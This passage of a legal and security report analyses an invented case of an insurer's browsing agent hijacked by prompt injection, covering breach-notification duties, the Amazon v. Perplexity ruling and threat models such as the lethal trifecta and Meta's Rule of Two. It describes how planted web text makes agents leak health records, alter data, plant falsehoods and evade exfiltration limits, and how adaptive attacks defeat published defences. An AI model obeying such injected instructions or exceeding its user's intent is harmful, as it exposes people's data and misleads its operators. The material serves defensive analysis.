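Fines are usually far below the maximum. Authorities weigh factors such as the seriousness of the infringement, the kind of data, the steps the company took to limit the harm and its cooperation. In a 2023 ruling on the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, the Court of Justice held that an authority may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

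### Whether a successful injection proves inadequate security

A successful injection does not by itself prove that the insurer's security was inadequate. The Court of Justice rejected the same inference about an ordinary cyberattack in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21).

In July 2019, Bulgarian media revealed that hackers had broken into the tax agency's computer system and that personal data from it had appeared online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One claimant, VB, sought 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that somebody might misuse her data, or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was deficient. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

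The judges ruled that unauthorised access by a third party is not enough to show that security was inadequate. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, which they read as a system for managing risks rather than eliminating them. They also noted that the GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, which a controller could never do after an attack if the attack itself were conclusive proof against it. By the same reasoning, a successful prompt injection should not by itself prove a violation of Article 32.

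However, the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate. The judges reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove that it was not. If the evidence at trial leaves the question open, the insurer loses on that point. A company that kept no record of what its browsing agent read and did may be unable to show which safeguards were working.

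A national court has to examine the insurer's security in two stages, first identifying the risks of a breach, including their likelihood and severity, and then asking whether the measures suited those risks. It must look at what the measures contained, how the company applied them and what effect they had in practice. A written rule against using agents on medical records would therefore carry little weight if nobody enforced it. The judges also held that an expert's report is neither always necessary nor sufficient to decide the matter. A court would probably treat a vendor's 0% attack success rate in the same way, as one piece of evidence.

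The insurer could reasonably argue that if developers may never fully prevent prompt injection, as David C concluded, no product on the market could have guaranteed the members' safety. But that argument is also evidence that the danger was well known. A court could accept that the insurer could not make the model immune and still ask why a compromised agent was able to reach 1,200 diagnoses and send them out.

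The AEPD's guide makes that question harder to answer. It adopts a "Rule of 2" as a minimum, under which an organisation should never let an agent combine three abilities: processing uncontrolled outside content, reaching sensitive data and acting automatically. The invented insurer's agent had all three, since it read suppliers' pages, could open the claims system and could submit forms without asking. The guide isn't binding law, but members in Spain could cite it as evidence of what their own regulator considered basic security months earlier.

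The insurer also cannot avoid paying compensation just because a criminal carried out the attack. It must prove that it was not "in any way" responsible for the event that caused the damage. It could try to show that its own failing did not cause the harm. For example, if it had not trained its staff, it might argue that training would not have helped the claims handler notice hidden text on a supplier's page. The argument would fail if the court found that another shortcoming, such as the agent's unrestricted access to the claims system, had made the theft possible.

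The Court of Justice also ruled in VB's case that fear alone can count as damage, even if nobody has yet misused the data. The claimant has to show that they suffered this fear, and the court hearing the claim has to check that it is well founded. That should be easier to prove if an attacker has the claimant's diagnosis than if the attacker has only an email address. If all 600 Spanish members received the amount VB asked for, the total would be about €306,000, but this is only an illustration because the Court of Justice left the outcome of VB's claim to the Bulgarian courts.

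### US health data: HIPAA

For the 600 American members, the main federal rule is the Breach Notification Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle medical information for them. The company that runs the agent's model would usually be a "business associate" of the insurer, a role similar to a processor's.

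The rule presumes that any impermissible use or disclosure of unprotected health information is a breach. To avoid giving notice, the insurer must show a low probability that the information was compromised. It has to consider what the information was, who received it, whether that person acquired or viewed it, and how far the insurer has reduced the risk. With names and diagnoses on an attacker's server, the insurer has almost no chance of showing that.

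The insurer must notify the affected members without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 calendar days after discovering the breach. An insurer that has the information it needs after two weeks should not wait for the deadline. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the insurer must notify the Department of Health and Human Services at the same time as the members. If it affects more than 500 residents of one state, the insurer must also notify prominent media outlets there. The invented case, with 600 residents, meets both conditions.

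HIPAA's notification period can start earlier than the GDPR's. The insurer discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it or would have known through reasonable diligence. If a careful security team would have caught the transfer on Monday, the 60 days run from Monday. The insurer is also treated as knowing what its employees and agents know, but "agent" here has its legal meaning, so information held by the browsing agent's software would not start the period.

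State laws add duties, some with shorter deadlines. Many states have adopted versions of a model law that requires insurers to notify the state's insurance commissioner, often within three days of determining that an incident occurred. The invented case isn't set in a named state, so its timeline covers only the federal rules.

### Disclosure to investors: Form 8-K

A company listed in the United States must also inform its shareholders. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required US companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a public report of important events. Foreign companies generally use a different form, so the example assumes the insurer reports as a US company.

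The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence "on or conducted through" a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. The words "conducted through" fit a hijacked agent, which uses the company's own browser and accounts without breaking into them.

The company must file a report with the SEC within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, even if it discovered the leak earlier. The SEC requires it to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovery. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The report must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper the response. The US Attorney General can delay publication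 if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

A theft of 1,200 records might not be material to a large insurer, because the cost of notices and compensation may barely affect its profits. The company may therefore have to notify the AEPD about an incident that it never reports to shareholders. But the SEC expects companies judging materiality to also consider harm to reputation and customer relationships, and the prospect of lawsuits or investigations. A small leak could be material if it revealed that the same weakness exposed every member's records.

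### Two European security laws: NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 is an EU directive on cybersecurity in important sectors such as energy, transport, banking and healthcare. An organisation it covers must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Insurers are not on its list of sectors, so it would not apply to the invented insurer, but a hospital whose agent leaked the same records might have to report under it.

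Insurers instead fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on the computer systems of financial firms, which has applied since January 2025. A firm must report a major incident to its financial supervisor within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If the firm classifies the incident as major only after those 24 hours, it has four hours from that point. It must send a second report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one about a month later.

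An incident can be major if it affects critical services and involves successful, malicious and unauthorised access that may lead to data loss. Claims handling is central to an insurer's business, so the invented incident probably qualifies. The attacker had no right to use the session, so a supervisor would be unlikely to accept an argument from the insurer that the access was authorised because the session was valid.

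### The legal timeline of the invented incident

The table applies these rules to the invented insurer. It assumes that the insurer covers its Spanish members through a company authorised in Spain, that it classifies the incident as major under DORA, and that no public holidays fall within the period.

| Who is told | Rule | What starts the clock | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish insurance supervisor | DORA, first report | Classification as major, with an outer limit that runs from awareness on Tuesday | Four hours after classification, and by Wednesday at 15:00 |
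| AEPD | GDPR, Article 33 | Awareness, on Tuesday at 15:00 | Friday at 15:00 |
| 600 members in Spain | GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to create a high risk | No fixed date, but without undue delay |
| Investors, through the SEC | Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | The decision that the incident is material | The following Monday if the insurer decides on Tuesday, or no filing if it is not material |
| 600 members in the US state | HIPAA | Discovery, on Tuesday | Day 60, a Saturday |
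| US Department of Health and Human Services | HIPAA | Discovery, on Tuesday | With the members' notices, by day 60 |
| Media in the US state | HIPAA | Discovery, on Tuesday | Day 60 |

The first deadline comes 24 hours after the insurer confirms the leak, when it may know little more than the name of the outside site and which records the handler's account opened. Its statement to the insurance supervisor on Wednesday and its notice to the AEPD on Friday will therefore contain estimates, which it can correct later. The insurer should keep the two documents consistent, since a discrepancy could suggest that it misled one of the regulators.

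The law allows almost two months for the American notices, but the insurer would find it hard to wait that long. Once it writes to its Spanish members, the news is likely to reach its American members and the press, and a regulator could ask why the Americans were told of the theft weeks later.

### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have published a fine or judgment over a data leak caused by a hijacked browsing agent. In the nearest reported cases, employees entered personal data into chatbots, as happened at the Dutch medical practice. Those employees chose to share the data, so the cases don't settle how an authority would judge a company whose agent obeyed an attacker.

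The AEPD received more than 2,700 breach notifications in 2025, but few notifications anywhere lead to a published decision. Cases also take years. The Bulgarian attack became public in July 2019, and the Court of Justice did not rule on it until December 2023. Even if an agent had leaked medical records on the day Atlas or Comet first became available, the case might still be under investigation.

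## Rules a hijacked agent can break without leaking data

A hijacked agent can cause a company to break the law even if no data leaves its systems. For example, it can change a record, make a payment, accept a contract or publish a statement from the user's account. An investigation may also find that the company's ordinary use of the agent was already unlawful. To tell which breaches the hijacking caused, an investigator can ask whether the company would have broken the same rule if the agent had never read the injected instructions.

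The AEPD's guide similarly separates prompt injection from threats that arise from processing the organisation has authorised, such as excessive retention and weak access policies. The distinction matters because a company may be able to show that it took reasonable care against attackers, but it cannot blame them for its own failure to sign a contract with its model provider.

### Altered and deleted records

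European regulators distinguish breaches of integrity (unauthorised changes) and availability (lost access or data) from breaches of confidentiality, and the GDPR's breach rules cover all three. In a variation on the invented incident, the agent sends nothing out but changes the diagnosis codes of 40 members and deletes 15 open claims. The insurer has suffered both an integrity and an availability breach. A wrong code could lead the insurer to refuse payment for a treatment, so it would probably have to notify the AEPD on the usual timetable.

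If the insurer restores the 15 claims from a backup within an hour, the deletion may have harmed nobody, and an internal record of the breach may be enough. The altered codes are harder to repair because the records still look complete. The system's log lists the agent's 40 changes under the claims handler's name, alongside any changes the handler made that day.

In the United States, HIPAA's Security Rule separately requires health insurers to protect electronic medical information from improper alteration or destruction. The agent had to open the records to change them, so the insurer might also have to report the access as a breach, even though nobody outside the company received any data.

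A hijack can also cause harm without changing any stored record. Trail of Bits put false information in a PDF and in a text file on GitHub, and got agents to state that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. It also got them to recommend an invented company that supposedly made AI training 100 times cheaper. The planted text hid the manipulation by making the agent give a harmless description when the user asked for a summary. If a claims handler rejected a claim because of a false answer like this, the insurer would be responsible for the decision and could face a complaint under insurance law and under the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate.

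### Payments made in the user's name

Who bears the loss from a forged payment depends mainly on whether the account holder authorised it. Under PSD2, the EU's payment services directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank's record of a correct login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. A consumer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

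PSD2 also makes forged payments harder. For most online payments, the bank must ask for a second proof of identity, such as a code from the user's phone, and link it to the amount and the payee. An agent that controls only the browser cannot supply that code. But banks can exempt small payments and payments to payees on the user's trusted list. A user might also approve the request on their phone, thinking it is part of the task they gave the agent, and the bank could then argue that they authorised the payment.

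Companies have less protection. PSD2 allows them to agree with their bank to different rules on proof and liability. In the United States, business transfers generally fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank followed it in good faith, the customer may have to bear the loss from an order it never authorised. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the order did not come from someone who had gained access to the customer's systems. A company would struggle to prove that if an attacker had used an agent in an employee's browser.

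### Contracts and consents

A contract can be valid even if software accepted it and no person saw the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If a hijacked agent makes a purchase, the seller could argue that the order came through the customer's valid session, while the customer could argue that the agent was following an attacker's instructions. The Act long predates attacks that redirect a buyer's software through a web page, and its text does not settle who should win.

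In 2024, the UN's trade law commission adopted a model law with an optional provision on automated actions. Under it, a party cannot rely on such an action if that party knew or should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected it. A seller who planted the injection therefore could not enforce the purchase, but an innocent hotel could probably enforce a booking. The model law has no force until a country adopts it. Consumers in the EU can withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but this right does not cover hotel bookings for specific dates or purchases by companies.

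The GDPR requires consent to the use of personal data to be a specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's own wishes. If a hijacked agent clicks "accept", the click reflects the attacker's wishes. The website then has a record that looks like consent but gives it no valid legal basis for using the data. As the controller of that processing, the website must be able to prove consent.

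A hijacked agent can also give an outside application permission to access the user's account. That permission may remain after the user closes the browser or changes the password. An employer that only resets the employee's password could therefore leave the attacker with access, and a regulator could treat this as a new security failure.

### Public statements and browsing histories

Shapira and colleagues got an agent to post a false confession on Twitter, which harmed only the test account's owner. A post that accused someone else could lead to a defamation claim against the account holder, who would have to show that an attacker caused it. If a listed company's account published false profit figures, investors might sue for fraud. The main US rule against securities fraud requires intent to deceive, or at least recklessness, which fits the attacker better than the company. The company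 would have a weaker defense if it discovered the post and left it up.

Trail of Bits also warns that an attacker can fill a user's browsing history with illegal websites, because some agentic browsers record the pages an agent visits or let the agent add entries itself. Offences involving illegal material often require knowledge. US federal law on child sexual abuse images, for example, punishes people who knowingly possess them or knowingly access them intending to view them. A history entry that an agent created does not prove that the user did either.

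An entry in the browsing history could be enough for an employer or the police to open an investigation, and the user would have to explain a visit they never made. An employer that dismissed someone based on the history alone could face a claim for unfair dismissal in countries that allow one. The employer would need to know whether the person or the agent opened the page, which an ordinary browsing history does not record.

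### Rules the company was already breaking

Even in legitimate work, the agent sends members' records to the model provider, which needs a processing contract with the insurer. An employee who uses a personal subscription at work has probably accepted the provider's consumer terms, which leaves the insurer without such a contract. After a hijack, investigators would find months of these transfers as well as the attacker's few minutes of activity.

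If the provider handles the data outside the European Economic Area, the insurer also needs a lawful basis for the transfer. For a US provider, this is usually certification under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework or standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The AEPD expects the controller to include the transfer in its register of processing activities and to tell the people concerned, including the employees who use the agent and the people whose records it reads, about any new recipients. If the safeguards are missing, the AEPD advises redesigning the agent or choosing another one.

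An organisation must have a legal basis for any additional processing that an agent introduces. For health data, it must also find an exception to the general ban on using such data. Using an agent does not automatically create new processing, however. In one of the AEPD's examples, an organisation replaces the administrator who books its travel with an in-house agent that consults the same services, so the processing stays the same and needs no new legal basis.

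The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits processing to the data necessary for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. The agent could download the whole list, but it could instead ask the organiser about that one person. Browsing agents tend to collect too much because they read whole pages. To check the date of one claim in the invented insurer's system, the agent might send the model a screenshot that also shows the member's diagnosis and address.

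The data may then stay in the agent's memory and logs. The AEPD gives the example of a customer service agent that saves old complaints to answer new ones better, and questions whether it needs the past customers' personal data. Logs can also contain information about people whose data should never have been processed. The organisation must be able to find all this data when someone asks to see or erase it. An employer could also use the logs to build detailed profiles of its staff.

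Poor retention practices can make a later hijack worse, especially if the agent uses one memory for several kinds of work. In the invented incident, if the agent's memory had been full of old claims, the attacker could also have obtained diagnoses from it, including those of people whose records the agent did not open that day.

But deleting everything immediately would leave the insurer without the records it needs to defend its security in court. The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping an agent's logs. An insurer could reasonably keep a list of the pages the agent visited and the actions it took for some months, restrict who can see it, and delete the screenshots much sooner. It would find it harder to justify keeping a complete copy of every page indefinitely.

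A regulator can penalise these failures even if it accepts that the insurer could not have prevented the injection. If it finds several infringements in the same or linked processing, Article 83 of the GDPR caps the total fine at the maximum for the most serious one.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent may also break a website's own rules. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay in the public parts of its website, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the Comet browser's agent entered customers' signed-in accounts without identifying itself. No attacker had hijacked the agent, which was working as designed and shopping for customers at their request. The dispute is whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent into a site that forbids it.

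Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet had entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's (MediaPost, *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*). She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused her order about a week later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). It cancelled the order on 4 August.

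The appeal judges' reasoning depended on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the agent takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions in return. On the evidence before the judges, only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. The judges took that word to mean a person and regarded the agent as a tool. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

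According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent. They limited the ruling to the CFAA and the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) points out that the result could differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. Agents that run in a remote browser may work this way.

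The ruling also leaves Amazon free to enforce its terms of service. In an earlier dispute, the data company hiQ won a Ninth Circuit ruling that collecting public LinkedIn pages did not violate the CFAA. But Ropes & Gray note that a lower court later found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, since the judges identified them as the ones accessing the site.

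On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the ruling would expose website owners to agents' "rogue actions", according to MLex (2026). This argument is the closest the dispute has come to addressing hijacking. The court rejected Amazon's request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint. It had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its store. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with the activity of Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the factual basis of the August ruling would be in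 doubt. No further ruling appears to have followed by early December.

For now, a user's permission protects Perplexity from Amazon's hacking claim on the facts the Ninth Circuit accepted, but the website's terms still apply. In the invented incident, the insurer may have breached a supplier's terms as soon as the claims handler sent the agent to compare prices, before the agent read any injected instructions. The court did not consider who "accesses" a computer through a hijacked agent. If the agent is only a tool and the handler did not intend it to open those records, the attacker would seem to be the one who accessed them under the court's reasoning.

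### Financial services

Financial firms must supervise their staff, keep records of their business and act only with their customers' authority. A hijacked agent can interfere with all these duties. FINRA, the private body that oversees US brokers under the SEC, said in 2024 that its rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, it warned that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, mishandle sensitive data, or take so many steps that a firm could not reconstruct what had happened. It suggested that firms monitor agents' access to systems, track their actions and decide where a person must approve them.

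FINRA requires firms to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to comply with the rules. If an attacker used a broker's agent to place trades in a client's account, the trades would be unauthorised, and the firm would probably have to reverse them or compensate the client. Whether the firm had also broken the supervision rule would depend on its precautions. A firm that had let the agent trade without approval, despite FINRA's warning, would struggle to show that its system was reasonably designed. The SEC's examination priorities for 2026 similarly included checking whether firms had adequate policies for supervising their use of AI.

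SEC rules also require brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years, and some other records for six. A broker's electronic archive must either prevent changes or keep an audit trail that lets the firm recreate the original of an altered or deleted record. That would help the firm repair the damage after a hijack. But if the audit trail identifies who made each change, it would probably name the employee whose session the agent used. The firm could keep every required record and still be unable to show that its employee did not make the change.

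A message an agent sends to a client is clearly a business communication. It is less certain whether the firm must also keep the user's instructions to the agent and the agent's intermediate steps. FINRA's report suggests storing prompt and output logs, which would also help an investigator. US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion in total over staff messages on applications the firms did not record. An employee who lets an agent answer clients through a personal account could create the same problem, and a hijacked agent could do so without the employee's knowledge.

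Investment firms in the EU generally have to keep records of client communications about orders for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks. This duty gives them a legal basis under the GDPR for keeping those messages, but not for keeping every screenshot an agent took while writing them.

The invented insurer's Spanish company is subject to EU insurance supervision. In an opinion published in August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) told national supervisors that insurers remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy from others. It expects insurers to keep appropriate records and protect these systems against outsiders who try to change how the systems behave.

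DORA covers data leaks and also incidents that damage the integrity or availability of data. The insurer could therefore have to report the 40 altered codes and 15 deleted claims to the insurance supervisor if the incident met the threshold for "major". DORA also requires the insurer to keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. If the claims handler had installed the agent without approval, the agent's supplier would probably be missing from that register, and the supervisor could discover this while investigating the hijack.

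## Threat models used to assess these incidents

A threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it and how, and what would stop each attack. A company can build one before it installs a browsing agent, or use one after an incident to check that its investigators have not skipped a step.

In the invented incident, a useful threat model would help the insurer identify five linked events. The agent took instructions from a supplier's page, opened members' records, passed them to the company that runs the language model, and sent them to an outside website. The access log then recorded only the claims handler's name. These events created several legal duties, which most threat models don't cover.

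### Trail of Bits' data-flow model

Trail of Bits published a threat model for agentic browsers that follows data as the agent moves it. The analyst starts with a list of the agent's tools, such as opening a page, reading a file or filling in a form, and then divides the system into four trust zones, which are parts whose data and code deserve the same degree of trust:

- The chat context contains the conversation, the agent's loop and its local state.
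- Third-party servers run the language model if an outside company provides it. Data sent there has left the user's control.
- Browsing origins are the websites the user visits, and each one is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' websites and malicious documents.

Each tool moves data between zones, and the analyst sorts the risky movements into four classes of violation.

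| Class | Movement of data | In the invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent reads the supplier's page |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From a browsing origin into the chat context, and on to any third-party server | The agent opens the members' records |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat context into a browsing origin | Does not occur |
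| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat context to the external network | The agent submits the records to an outside form |

The result is a list of the attacks that the agent's tools make possible. INJECTION alone can make the agent give false answers. INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN can sign the user in to an attacker's account. INJECTION with CTX_OUT leaks whatever is already in the chat, which may not be private. A full leak of data from the user's accounts requires INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT, and the invented incident has all three. The variation in which the agent alters 40 diagnosis codes and sends nothing out combines INJECTION, CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN.

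A single tool can be enough to leak data. A tool that opens web pages with the user's cookies can bring in hostile text, load a signed-in page, and send data out in the URL of its next request. The insurer's agent could therefore still have leaked data without the ability to fill in forms.

Assigning the classes takes some judgement. Trail of Bits labels its Instagram attack INJECTION and CTX_OUT but not CTX_IN, although the agent collected contacts' names from a signed-in account. Another analyst might reasonably add CTX_IN, because those names were not in the chat when the attack began.

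The classes also don't show whether the user wanted the data to move. An agent that emails a colleague a summary of a private document moves data in the same way as one that leaks it. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes two failures. In "attribution confusion", the agent cannot tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. In a "data flow violation", sensitive data from one tool enters another tool's input, across a boundary that the software should have enforced. The paper notes that a data flow violation can occur even when every action matches the user's intent, as happened when BrowserOS copied private text into a summary with no attacker involved.

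The insurer therefore has to explain why the agent obeyed the supplier's page and why nothing stopped diagnoses from reaching an unknown website. A language model that resisted injections better would reduce attribution confusion, but any injection that succeeded could still send data from the claims system to an outside site.

This threat model does not measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do. A leaked city name and 1,200 leaked diagnoses produce the same pattern of violations. The four classes also leave out ordinary software flaws, which Trail of Bits warns about separately. Many agentic browsers use versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could use an injection to send the agent to a page that exploits an unpatched flaw and takes over the whole browser.

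### Willison's lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a much shorter test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. These three conditions correspond roughly to CTX_IN, INJECTION and CTX_OUT.

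To apply the test, the user only has to list what the agent can do and check for the three abilities. An agent with all three is open to data theft. The test doesn't require a diagram or an estimate of how well the language model resists attacks. It suits people who connect several tools to an agent themselves, since tools that are each safe alone may together provide all three abilities. Some tools provide all three on their own, such as Willison's example of a GitHub connector that could read problem reports written by strangers, open private repositories and publish changes.

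Willison deliberately disregards the agent's resistance to injection. Vendors claim their filters catch 95% of attacks, but Willison argues that 95% is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study that Willison discusses in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), supports this view. Its 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting their methods to each defence. They got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Human testers in a competition with 500 participants defeated all 12. The rates apply to defences from 2025 or earlier, but they are a good reason to have at least one test that assumes an injection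 will succeed.

The invented insurer's agent had all three parts of the trifecta, and removing any one of them would have prevented the theft. For example, if the handler's browser had not been signed in to the claims system, the agent would have had no records to send.

Establishing that an agent cannot communicate externally is harder than it looks. Willison (2026) describes a protection in Claude's chat product that restricted its web tool to addresses the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site where the agent's choice of links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed that route. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to approved domains, but these included the company's own file service, where an attacker could also have an account. Someone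 applying the trifecta could easily have judged both products unable to send data to an attacker.

Willison acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft. It would not cover an agent that altered diagnosis codes or deleted claims without contacting the outside world.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes that gap by including any action that changes something. The rule draws on the trifecta and on a similarly named policy for Chromium, under which code should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privileges. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

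- **[A]** It can process untrustworthy input.
- **[B]** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **[C]** It can change state or communicate externally.

A developer identifies which of the three properties a task needs and removes one if the agent has all three. If the task requires all three, the agent should not act on its own, and at a minimum a person or another reliable check should approve its actions.

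Meta gives an example for each pair. An internal coding agent has [B] and [C], so its developers filter out material from untrusted authors. A travel assistant has [A] and [B], so it asks for confirmation before booking anything and cannot visit web addresses it composed itself. A web research assistant has [A] and [C], so it runs in a restricted browser with no saved logins.

The claims handler's request resembles the web research example. To compare suppliers, the agent had to read their pages and perhaps fill in an enquiry form, but it did not need any member's records. It had access to those records ([B]) only because the claims system was open in the same browser. If the insurer had applied the rule to this task, it could have seen that removing [B] would not hinder the handler's work.

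Meta uses "session" to mean a single context window, so a new session starts without the text the agent read before. Starting one would have cleared the supplier's instructions from the agent's history, but the browser would still have been signed in to the claims system. The insurer would have to check what the browser could reach as well as what the context window contained.

Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* but added an objection. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state "safe", yet an agent with both can do harm without private data, for instance by ordering goods or posting abuse. Willison noted that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. One of the rule's authors accepted the criticism, and Meta changed the diagram to show that the rule sets a minimum.

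Meta also lists risks the rule does not cover, including an agent's own mistakes and false information in its answers. An agent with only [A] and [B] could still give a claims handler a false reason to reject a claim.

### The Spanish authority's version

The AEPD, which adopts the rule as a minimum, describes three configurations that an organisation could manage:

| What the agent can do | What the AEPD requires |
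|---|---|
| Process uncontrolled information and reach sensitive information | No automatic action with an effect inside or outside the organisation, unless a person supervises it |
| Reach sensitive information and act automatically | Guarantees of the integrity and security of the information it uses |
| Process uncontrolled information and act automatically | No access to sensitive information or personal data |

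The AEPD counts changes to an agent's long-term memory as automatic actions, along with copying sensitive information to another store inside the organisation. A developer who thinks of actions as visible events, such as emails or payments, could overlook both. An agent that compares suppliers and submits enquiries without supervision should not have access even to the staff directory, because it contains personal data.

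According to the AEPD, the Rule of 2 concerns only security and is a starting point for a fuller analysis. The organisation must also check that the agent's information is complete, current and free of bias, that the agent uses no more personal data than necessary, and that it respects the additional limits on decisions involving health data or children. An agent could therefore satisfy the rule and still break the GDPR's principle of data minimisation.

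### An agent that needs all three abilities

In another invented variation, a clinic emails the insurer to ask about a member's treatment. The handler asks the agent to read the email, look up the claim and reply. The email comes from outside, the claim contains health data, and the reply leaves the company, so the task needs all three properties. Under both Meta's rule and the AEPD's version, the agent may not complete it alone.

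Requiring the handler to approve the reply is not a reliable solution, because people often approve actions they should stop. Willison discusses an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which 1,053 paid software developers supervised a coding agent. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the developers refused it. According to Anthropic, the auto mode in its coding agent would have blocked 89% of these commands.

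Anthropic used the study to argue for auto mode, and computer commands are harder to read than an email to a clinic. A handler who sees the recipient and full text of one reply has a better chance of noticing a problem, but that chance is probably much lower if they approve a hundred replies a day. Meta itself warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. The insurer could therefore follow the rule exactly and gain little protection.

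The insurer could also divide the task. Meta allows an agent to start with [A] and [C], then make a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems but removes its ability to communicate. The agent could read the clinic's email and look up a medical term online, then lose its outside connection before opening the claim. It could write a draft, but the handler would have to send it.

This stops the agent from sending the claim to an attacker by itself. But the clinic's email remains in the agent's context, so hidden instructions could still add false statements or other members' details to the draft. The handler would save time on writing but still have to read every draft properly.

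### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised the STRIDE threat model at Microsoft in 1999. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing someone's identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

A team using STRIDE draws a diagram of the people, programs and data stores in a system and the data that flows between them. The team marks the boundaries where the level of trust changes, then considers which of STRIDE's six threat categories apply to each part. This produces a list of possible threats, which the team has to rank by another method.

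For the invented incident, the diagram would show the handler, the agent, the model company, the claims system, the supplier's site and the attacker's site. The supplier's page involves spoofing, because its text passes for a request from the handler. The attacker also gains privileges, because someone who could only write on a web page can now use the handler's access to the claims system. Information disclosure occurs when the records reach the attacker and when the model company receives a copy the insurer did not intend to send. Repudiation is a problem because the access log records the attacker's actions under the handler's name. Tampering and denial of service are absent, but they would describe the 40 altered codes and the 15 deleted claims in the earlier variation.

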